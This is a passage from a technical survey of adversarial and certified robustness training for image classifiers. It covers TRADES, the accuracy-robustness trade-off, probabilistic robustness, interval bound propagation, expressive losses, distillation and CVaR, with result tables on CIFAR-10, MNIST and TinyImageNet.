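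Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a toy problem. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack, because an attack can always move the input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as β falls to zero and the second as β grows without limit, because the consistency term then outweighs the loss on the labels.

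On real data the change is gradual. The following results are for a small network on CIFAR-10 with ε ≈ 8/255, and for MNIST with ε = 0.1.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
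| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each additional point of robust accuracy meant losing steadily more clean accuracy as β rose. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gained 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 4 to 5 gained only a third of a point. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range of β, so there was little conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

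With a larger CIFAR-10 network, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. Mądry's method, PGD training, reached 87.30% and 47.04% against the same twenty-step attack, so TRADES at β = 1 was better on both measures. But when Robey and colleagues ran both methods, TRADES had 1.5 points more robust accuracy than PGD training and 4 points less clean accuracy.

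### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some conflict is unavoidable, and they prove it for a constructed example. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also d weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

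An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so that together they indicate the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1. A classifier can therefore use the weak features and be accurate but vulnerable to the attack, or use the strong feature and have 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

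This holds for any classifier. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it can be right about only one of them. Inputs of the first kind are 19 times as common as the second (95% against 5%), so a classifier with a clean error rate of e can have a robust accuracy of at most 19e. For example, 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

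Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reply that this can't be the whole explanation for real images. People can't see the perturbations, so they classify the perturbed images as accurately as the originals. Large networks can also represent very complicated rules. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to limited data and show that adding even correctly labelled examples can make a model worse.

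Their proof concerns linear regression, and a simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose the correct output is 1·a + 0·b, and the training data contain no information about inputs a and b. A standard method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, here 0 and 0. If we then add an example with a = b = 1 and the correct output, 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The weight on a has moved halfway to its correct value, but the weight on b, which was correct, is now wrong. If b has more than three times the variance of a in ordinary inputs, the average squared error goes up. The harm disappears once there are enough varied examples to determine every weight.

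Experiments give mixed results on how the amount of training data affects the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both patterns could hold over different ranges of training-set size. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a concurrent theoretical analysis by Min and others, in which the gap for small perturbations first widens with more data and then closes.

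A more practical test is whether extra data can narrow the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training, which first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, then uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones. A second classifier trains on both sets with a clean loss and an adversarial loss. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the second model's clean error is no higher than the first's and that its error under attack is equally low. On CIFAR-10 they added 500,000 unlabelled images:

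| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised clean and robust accuracy for both robust methods. They also narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between PGD training and ordinary training, from 7.9 points when neither used them to 4.6 points when both did. The mixture of losses also mattered. A variant that used the unlabelled images only to reward consistent predictions reached 56.5% robust accuracy but just 83.2% clean accuracy.

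The size of the conflict also depends on which changes the attacker may make. Raghunathan and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts instead of pixel changes. Training on the worst of ten random transformations then raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training reached 75.1% robust accuracy and 95.8% clean accuracy.

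Tsipras's example proves that a conflict between accuracy and robustness can be inherent in a problem, but the self-training results show that part of the gap on CIFAR-10 was not inherent. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) returns to the idea of weak features. In the models it analyses, the trade-off comes entirely from features that help accuracy but that an attacker can easily alter. The paper leaves open how to identify these features in a real classifier and what to replace them with. All the CIFAR-10 accuracies above date from 2017 to 2022, so they are useful for comparing training methods but do not show how robust the best classifiers are now.

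### Ignoring a small fraction of perturbations

Probabilistic robustness, the method of Robey and colleagues that ignores a small fraction ρ of perturbations, avoids much of the conflict by asking for less. It minimises

E[ u_ρ(x, y) ],

where u_ρ(x, y) is the smallest number that the loss on x + δ exceeds with probability at most ρ, when δ is drawn at random from the allowed range. If the loss only records right or wrong, an image counts as an error when more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations fool the classifier. With ρ = 0.01, up to ten in every thousand may do so at no cost.

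This quantity is hard to optimise directly, so training replaces it with the CVaR of the loss at risk level ρ, which is never lower than u_ρ. The algorithm estimates CVaR from random perturbations without searching through pixel space, so it takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

In their main theoretical result, Robey and colleagues compare the lowest possible error under their criterion with the lowest possible clean error for two classes of points. Each class is spread in a bell curve around its own centre in d dimensions, and perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. The difference between the two errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, up to one half, but does not shrink at ρ = 0.

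The geometry explains the jump. The best classifier in this problem has a flat boundary, so only movement straight towards the boundary matters. A worst-case perturbation moves a point the full distance ε in that direction, while a random one spreads its length over all d directions. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 99% of random perturbations move a point towards the boundary by less than about 4% of ε. Even if ρ is one in a million, this limit rises to only about 9%. The classifier therefore needs a much smaller safety margin and gives up very little accuracy, but it has very little protection against a worst-case perturbation.

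Robey and colleagues also prove that ignoring a fraction of perturbations can reduce the number of training examples needed. For any ρ₀ between 0 and one half, they construct a set of candidate classifiers for which full robustness needs a number of examples that grows with log(1/ρ₀). Ignoring a fraction ρ₀ of perturbations needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. The saving can therefore be arbitrarily large on some problems, but the proof does not establish a saving on image data.

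The table gives their experimental results, with ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.3 for MNIST. The last column is the share of images the classifier got right under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Data | Training | Clean | Under PGD attack | Right on 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
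| CIFAR-10 | Probabilistic | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.44% | 2.72% | 89.42% |
| SVHN | Adversarial (PGD) | 91.19% | 44.89% | 83.82% |
| SVHN | Probabilistic | 95.00% | 3.11% | 91.74% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.37% | 0.01% | 96.66% |
| MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.16% | 94.45% | 98.34% |
| MNIST | Probabilistic | 99.32% | 26.03% | 98.54% |

Probabilistic training came first on all three datasets by the measure it was designed for, and its clean accuracy was close to or above that of ordinary training. It led the best of the other methods tested by nearly six points on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.82 on SVHN and 0.20 on MNIST.

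The fourth column shows the drawback. An attacker searches for the fraction of perturbations that training ignored. On CIFAR-10, 88.55% of images withstood at least 99% of random perturbations, but PGD found one that caused an error for nearly every image, leaving 0.71% correct, slightly worse than ordinary training. Setting ρ to 0.01 bounds the chance of failure at 1% only if the perturbations are random, as sensor noise might be. If someone is choosing them, the chance of failure depends on how well that person can search, and ρ gives almost no information about it.

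### The geometric critique and repair

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, found a different flaw, which arises even without an attacker. The clean image is only one point in the range of perturbations, so it can fall within the ignored fraction. In their example, a thin spike of the other class's region extends into the correct class and contains a training point. The classifier mislabels that point but labels nearly everything around it correctly, so the objective assigns it no loss. The method can therefore accept errors on clean data that both ordinary and adversarial training would penalise, so it does not strictly lie between the two.

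Their repair charges for an image if the classifier gets it wrong or if too many of its perturbations fail. In the trainable version, the loss for each image is

max( ℓ(h(x), y), CVaR of the loss over perturbations of x ).

For right-or-wrong losses, this equals the ordinary error plus a penalty on correctly classified points that are too close to the decision boundary. TRADES also separates natural error from boundary error, but here the penalty depends on how much of the surrounding region is on the wrong side of the boundary. Bungert and colleagues prove that as ρ goes to zero, the lowest achievable value of either version approaches that of adversarial training. The classifier that achieves it may still differ from the one adversarial training would produce, unless the random perturbations also give enough weight to nearby real data points.

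In practice the repair made little difference. On CIFAR-10, with ρ at 0.3, it raised clean accuracy from 89.97% to 90.43% and accuracy under attack from 7.20% to 11.80%, but at 0.01 both figures fell slightly. Bungert and colleagues also tested 100 random perturbations of each CIFAR-10 image that a classifier got wrong. For the vast majority of these images, the classifier got every perturbation wrong. A few images showed the predicted flaw, with most perturbations classified correctly, and the repaired method produced such images about as often as the original. They attribute this to the estimate of CVaR, which relies on a small random sample in a space with thousands of dimensions.

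Bungert and colleagues' runs also cast some doubt on how well ρ controls the trade-off. Robey and colleagues had reported that lowering ρ lowers clean accuracy but increases resistance to attack. Bungert and colleagues used the same code and settings but chose the final models by clean accuracy on held-out images. On MNIST, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the original method's accuracy under attack from 1.68% to 10.76%. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered clean accuracy by 9 points, and accuracy under attack also fell, from 1.99% to 0.24%. Across the values of ρ they tried, at most 81.57% of CIFAR-10 images withstood 99% of random perturbations. That is well below the 88.55% in the original experiments and slightly below what Robey and colleagues had measured for plain adversarial training.

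## Mixing certified bounds with adversarial losses

An attack can miss a harmful perturbation, so a low adversarial loss does not prove that a classifier is robust. A low certified loss can prove this, because it is a computed upper bound on the loss over every allowed change to the image. But the bound is often far too pessimistic, and classifiers trained on it alone lose a lot of accuracy. Mixing it with an adversarial loss recovers much of that accuracy. For small perturbations, it also increases the number of images on which researchers can prove the classifier robust.

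### Interval bound propagation

Of the common ways to compute such a bound, interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation. It starts with a range of values for each pixel and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output.

Take a network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and one output z:

a = max(0, x + 1)

b = max(0, x)

z = a − b + 0.5

The output z is the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, so the network is right whenever z is above zero. Suppose the original input is 0 and an attacker may change it by up to 1, so x lies between −1 and 1. Then a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1. IBP's lower bound on the margin combines the lowest a with the highest b, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Its upper bound combines the highest a with the lowest b, which gives 2.5.

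The true range is much narrower. When x is between 0 and 1, a and b rise together and the margin stays at 1.5. When x is below 0, b is zero and the margin falls with a, reaching 0.5 at x = −1. The network is therefore right for every allowed input, but IBP can't prove it because its lower bound is negative. That bound combines a = 0, which happens only at x = −1, with b = 1, which happens only at x = 1, because IBP treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently.

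Further layers make the problem worse because they start from intervals that are already too wide. If another layer subtracted z from a copy of z, the result would always be 0, but IBP would give a range from −3 to 3.

The same rule works for a network of any size. To find a neuron's upper bound, IBP multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adds the results and the neuron's constant term. To find the lower bound, it swaps the two input bounds. The whole calculation can take as little compute as running the network twice, so it is practical to repeat at every training step.

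### Between the adversarial and the certified loss

The usual training loss for a two-label classifier is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin. If a gradient-based attack on the small network starts at x = 0.5, it stays at that point, because the margin is flat there and the gradient is zero.

| | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss, at x = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| True worst case, at x = −1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
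| Certified loss, from IBP | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and the certified loss. Finding it exactly is NP-hard for networks of this type, so training must use something easier to compute.

Training with only the adversarial loss produces networks that resist attacks but whose robustness is hard to prove. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. It classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under attack. But a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

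Training only on the interval bound propagation (IBP) loss makes the network less accurate. To lower this loss, training must keep the intervals narrow as well as keep the data away from the decision boundary, which severely restricts the weights. Tighter bounds than IBP's exist, but networks trained on them have usually performed worse, which researchers attribute to a loss that is less smooth and harder to minimise.

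The verifier can use stronger methods than training does. A common one is branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each case separately. In the small network, the verifier could split the inputs at x = 0. For x between −1 and 0, a is at least 0 and b is exactly 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the margin is again at least 0.5. Together, these two interval calculations prove that bound for all x between −1 and 1, which a single interval calculation over the whole range could not do.

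In a large network, the number of cases the verifier must check can grow exponentially, so researchers set a time limit for each image. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust within the limit. The true robust accuracy lies between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

### Expressive losses

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of mixtures with one adjustable weight, w. The paper calls a loss expressive if it equals the adversarial loss at w = 0 and the certified loss at w = 1, and rises continuously between them as w increases.

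Let L_adv and L_cert be the two losses, z_adv the margin on the attacked image, and z_low the lower bound on the margin from IBP. (With more than two labels, there is one margin for each wrong label.) Four expressive losses are:

- **MTL-IBP:** (1 − w) · L_adv + w · L_cert
- **CC-IBP:** L( (1 − w) · z_adv + w · z_low )
- **Exp-IBP:** L_adv^(1−w) · L_cert^w
- **SABR:** L( z_low over a box of radius w · ε near the attacked image )

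MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two losses. CC-IBP mixes the margins and computes one loss from the result, while Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the two losses. SABR, an earlier method by Müller and others, applies IBP to a smaller box within the allowed range of inputs. It centres the box on the point the attack found, moving it inwards if part of it would fall outside the allowed range. The true worst input may lie outside the box, so SABR's loss is not always an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The other three losses can also fall below the true worst case when w is less than 1.

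For the small network at w = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.59, CC-IBP and SABR give 0.47, and Exp-IBP gives 0.44. CC-IBP and SABR match the true worst case only by coincidence in this example. With the usual training loss, MTL-IBP never gives a lower loss than CC-IBP or Exp-IBP at the same w, so the same weight can make some methods more cautious than others.

Each of these formulas mixes an underestimate of the worst-case loss with an overestimate of it, and none includes the loss on clean images. Lowering w still tends to raise clean accuracy because it reduces the pressure to keep the intervals narrow.

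### Results at two radii

De Palma and colleagues compared their three new losses with the best published results for other methods. The table gives clean accuracy, then verified accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06% / 56.18% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| SABR | 79.89% / 63.28% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.71% / 35.27% |
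| Exp-IBP | 80.61% / 61.65% | 53.97% / 35.04% |

At radius 2/255, CC-IBP beat pure IBP by 12.03 percentage points in clean accuracy and 7.60 points in verified accuracy, even though IBP trains directly on a certified bound. The IBP network was twice as wide, so network size does not explain CC-IBP's lead.

Verified accuracy depends on how many images the network classifies correctly and on how many of those the verifier can prove robust. The verifier proved robustness for about 83% of the images that the IBP network classified correctly, and for about 80% with CC-IBP. Pure IBP therefore made proofs slightly easier, but its network classified far fewer images correctly.

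The mixture helped much less at 8/255. MTL-IBP gained 4.41 points of clean accuracy over IBP but only 0.47 points of verified accuracy. SortNet, a network with a specialised architecture, did better than any of these methods at that radius, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% verified accuracy.

The advantage at small radii on CIFAR-10 also held on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. At radius 1/255, CC-IBP reached 38.61% clean and 26.39% verified accuracy, compared with 25.40% and 19.92% for IBP.

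### Why the best weight changes with the radius

De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of values for w and tested them on 1,000 images to see how w affects the trade-off. At radius 2/255, the best compromises had w between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, about 0.01 for CC-IBP, and about 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, the best value was around 0.5 for all three methods.

The verifier is part of the reason. With a small radius, fewer neurons can switch on or off within the allowed range, so branch and bound has fewer cases to consider and can often complete a proof even if IBP's bound is loose. Training then needs only a small weight on the certified loss to keep the network easy enough to verify. With a larger radius, branch and bound is less effective, so training has to tighten the bounds more. A weaker verifier would also need a larger w.

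The scale of the losses matters too, as it did for policies A and B. When IBP's bounds are loose, the certified loss can be many times the adversarial loss, so even a weight of 0.01 can give it a large share of the total. (A later section covers the more important question of gradient size.)

Mao and colleagues provide separate evidence that training should tighten the bounds only as far as necessary. They measured how close IBP's intervals were to the narrowest possible ones, using a linear approximation of each network. At the small radii they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the methods with looser intervals consistently had higher verified accuracy. At the larger radii the pattern was unclear, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in verified accuracy.

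In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as w increased. Verified accuracy under branch and bound sometimes rose and then fell, so a developer who raised w too far could lower both.

### Closer approximations of the worst case

Earlier work assumed that a training loss closer to the true worst case would give a better trade-off. De Palma and colleagues tested this with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They trained networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, trying five values of w at each radius, and evaluated them on the other 20%. They could not compute the true worst-case loss, so they used branch and bound to calculate a tight upper bound on it for 100 images. They counted the network with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss as the best.

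The network whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss was not reliably the best. At 2/255, the better networks had training losses above the branch-and-bound loss, which is already an upper bound, so they overestimated the true worst case by more than it did. At 8/255, the better networks had training losses below the branch-and-bound loss. This is weaker evidence, because a loss below an upper bound might still be close to the true value.

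A likely explanation is that the training loss has to both estimate the worst case and produce a network that the verifier can handle. Loose intervals overestimate the risk, which can help with the second task. How much overestimation is useful depends on the verifier and the radius, so w has no single correct value and it is useful to be able to adjust it.

### A specialised optimiser against a fixed weight

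AdvIBP (Fan and Li, 2021) also combines the adversarial and IBP losses, but it uses a specialised optimiser to balance them during training. On CIFAR-10, it performed worse than MTL-IBP with a tuned, constant weight. At 2/255, AdvIBP had 59.39% clean and 48.34% verified accuracy, compared with 80.11% and 63.24% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, it had 47.14% and 33.43%, compared with 53.35% and 35.44%.

The optimiser may not be the main cause. Fan and Li also tried a fixed weight of 0.5 as a baseline at 8/255, and IBP could verify 26.22% of images for the resulting network. De Palma and colleagues used the same loss with the same weight and reached 34.61%. They attribute the difference of more than 8 points to their initialisation and regularisation, which keep IBP's bounds under control, and to the layer-by-layer training procedure that Fan and Li used. The comparison shows that a fixed weight can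 work very well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting the balance automatically.

### The Pareto re-evaluation

If training details can change verified accuracy by 8 points, comparing one published result per method may reflect differences in tuning more than differences between the methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared whole Pareto fronts instead. For each method, they searched over the mixing weight together with the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the strength of the attack and other settings. They ran 300 trials per method on each benchmark, guided the search with verification that takes little compute, and then applied branch and bound to the best networks.

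For each method, the table compares the results from its own publication with those of one of the retuned networks. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP that uses tighter bounds for the final output. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then verified accuracy.

| Data and radius | Method | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
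| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
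| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

Researchers had clearly under-tuned the older baselines. But mixing in an adversarial loss still helped at a radius of 2/255, where the retuned MTL-IBP network was about 8.5 points ahead of the retuned IBP network on both measures. Only MTL-IBP and SABR were on the combined Pareto front at that radius. SABR was generally better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP had the highest verified accuracy by a small margin.

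At 8/255, most of the advantage disappeared. Another retuned MTL-IBP network had 54.18% clean and 35.27% verified accuracy, 1.59 and 0.18 points above the IBP network in the table. Repeated training runs varied by up to half a point, so the difference in verified accuracy could be due to chance. All four methods contributed to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the highest verified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better where verified accuracy was the priority.

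The retuned IBP and CROWN-IBP networks owed part of their improvement to the clean loss. Early versions of IBP training used

κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_cert,

and lowered κ as training went on. Later researchers dropped the clean term as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that κ was one of the most influential settings for both methods, and that the best networks often spent longer training on clean images, with a larger κ, than earlier ones had. "IBP" in their comparison is thus often itself a mixture of an average-case loss and a certified worst-case loss. The small gap at 8/255 does not show that a pure certified loss is just as good as a mixture. It suggests that mixing in the clean loss can work about as well there as mixing in an adversarial loss.

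The researchers also tested the effect of changing w alone. They took the published settings for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and tried 20 values of w between 0.000001 and 1. With a verifier that needs less compute, this simple search was competitive with the full one at 8/255, but the full search found some better networks at 2/255. The simple search had the advantage of starting from settings that experts had tuned by hand.

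Nearly all these scores are probably higher than the methods would get on new images, because De Palma and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues both chose their settings by performance on the test images, as is common in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The scores are still useful for comparing methods tuned in the same way.

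### Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than verifiable ones, both on clean images and under attack. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of this accuracy to verifiable ones by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

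In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adds a distillation term to CC-IBP and calls the result CC-Dist. The term compares the values in the student's last hidden layer with the teacher's values for the clean image, and penalises the largest distance within a range. At w = 0 the range contains only the student's values on the attacked image, and at w = 1 it is IBP's full interval. The term therefore mixes attacks and certified bounds in the same proportion as the main loss.

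The table gives averages over six training runs. The accuracy under attack is for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Data and radius | Method | Clean | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
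| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |

Distillation improved all three measures at the small radii, by more than the variation between runs. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy was clear. The teachers were almost impossible to verify on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the verifier proved the teacher robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, compared with 64.4% for a student.

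Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the teacher away from the certified bounds altogether. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − w) · KL( teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image ) + w · L_cert.

AD-CERT is MTL-IBP with the adversarial loss replaced by a distillation term that compares the model's predictions with a teacher's. An ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but the distillation term is smallest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10%, the ideal margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. Unlike the adversarial loss, the distillation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss.

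AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. The attack in the distillation term appears essential. In a separate test at 2/255 without certified loss, a student trained to match the teacher's predictions only on clean images had 30.72% accuracy under attack, while one trained to match them on attacked images had 73.62%, slightly more than the teacher's 72.41%.

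The two research groups report different verified accuracy for CC-Dist. De Palma measured 64.43%, but Melis and colleagues measured only 59.80% when they trained CC-Dist and AD-CERT at 2/255 with the same teacher and settings. AD-CERT reached 65.20% in that comparison. Melis and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that tuning CC-Dist and its teacher further could narrow the gap. CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy in both groups' results, with 81.04% against 79.21% for AD-CERT in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

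Careful tuning may also matter as much as distillation. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT had 40.06% clean and 28.19% verified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues retuned an MTL-IBP network without a teacher, and it was almost as accurate on clean images and had 30.45% verified accuracy. Nobody has compared the distillation methods with the others across whole Pareto fronts.

### Certified losses and resistance to attack

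A certified loss can also make a network more resistant to attacks, even if the network is never verified. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured 36.11% accuracy under attack for SABR, only slightly above the 35.93% for PGD training. SABR's accuracy on clean images was 26 points lower, at 52.71% compared with 78.71%. EDAC, a more advanced form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% under attack and 78.95% on clean images.

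The case for certified losses is stronger at larger perturbation radii. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained seven-layer networks and tested them with AutoAttack. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten attack steps.

| Data and radius | IBP alone | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.43% | 37.32% | 40.14% |
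| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.72% | 18.19% | 21.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 16.73% | 11.47% | 15.14% |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 3.78% | 5.52% | 6.15% |

IBP clearly beat PGD-10 only on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, since the difference at 16/255 was within the variation between runs. IBP did worse than PGD-10 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

Mixtures were most useful for adversarial training with a single attack step. Single-step training needs much less computation than PGD, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack while its accuracy under stronger attacks drops to almost zero. Adding a certified loss prevented this in most of the settings tested. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, a deeper network trained with the mixture resisted AutoAttack better than one trained with PGD-5, and each epoch took less time.

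The ordinary weighted sum, MTL-IBP, worked less well on the deeper network, however. Before training, that network's IBP loss was more than ten billion times that of the seven-layer network. With a small weight w on the IBP loss, MTL-IBP behaved almost like the adversarial loss alone, and with a larger w it could become unstable. At 8/255, MTL-IBP had negligible accuracy under IBP verification at every weight tested, while Exp-IBP reached almost 20%. Exp-IBP works better because it mixes the logarithms of the losses, which greatly reduces the difference in scale.

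These gains came with a considerable loss of clean accuracy when the researchers chose w purely for resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, smaller weights could prevent catastrophic overfitting in the deeper network with little loss of clean accuracy, but they left the network less robust than it could have been.

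## Conditional value at risk and how it is optimised

Attacks and certified bounds both need a definite set of input changes to search or enclose. An agent that drives in traffic or trades shares faces random events instead, and the worst possible event may be too unlikely to justify training against it alone. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, is a compromise between the mean of all outcomes and the worst outcome.

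### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose ten runs of a policy have costs of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20. At a risk level of α = 0.2, the tail is the worst two runs, with costs of 8 and 20. The value at risk (VaR) is the cost at which the tail begins, which is 8. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the tail, which is 14.

| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 (the mean) |
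| 0.5 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 (the maximum) |

If only a fraction of a run falls within the α tail, that run is weighted by that fraction. At α = 0.25, the tail is two and a half runs, so CVaR is (20 + 8 + 2.5)/2.5, or 12.2.

VaR does not reflect how large the costs beyond it are. If the worst run's cost had been 2,000 instead of 20, VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 8, while CVaR would be 1,004. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give this as their reason for not training on a single VaR.

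### A threshold learned with the model

The definition of CVaR involves sorting outcomes, which is awkward for gradient-based training. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published an equivalent form without sorting:

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[ max(0, C − t) ] },

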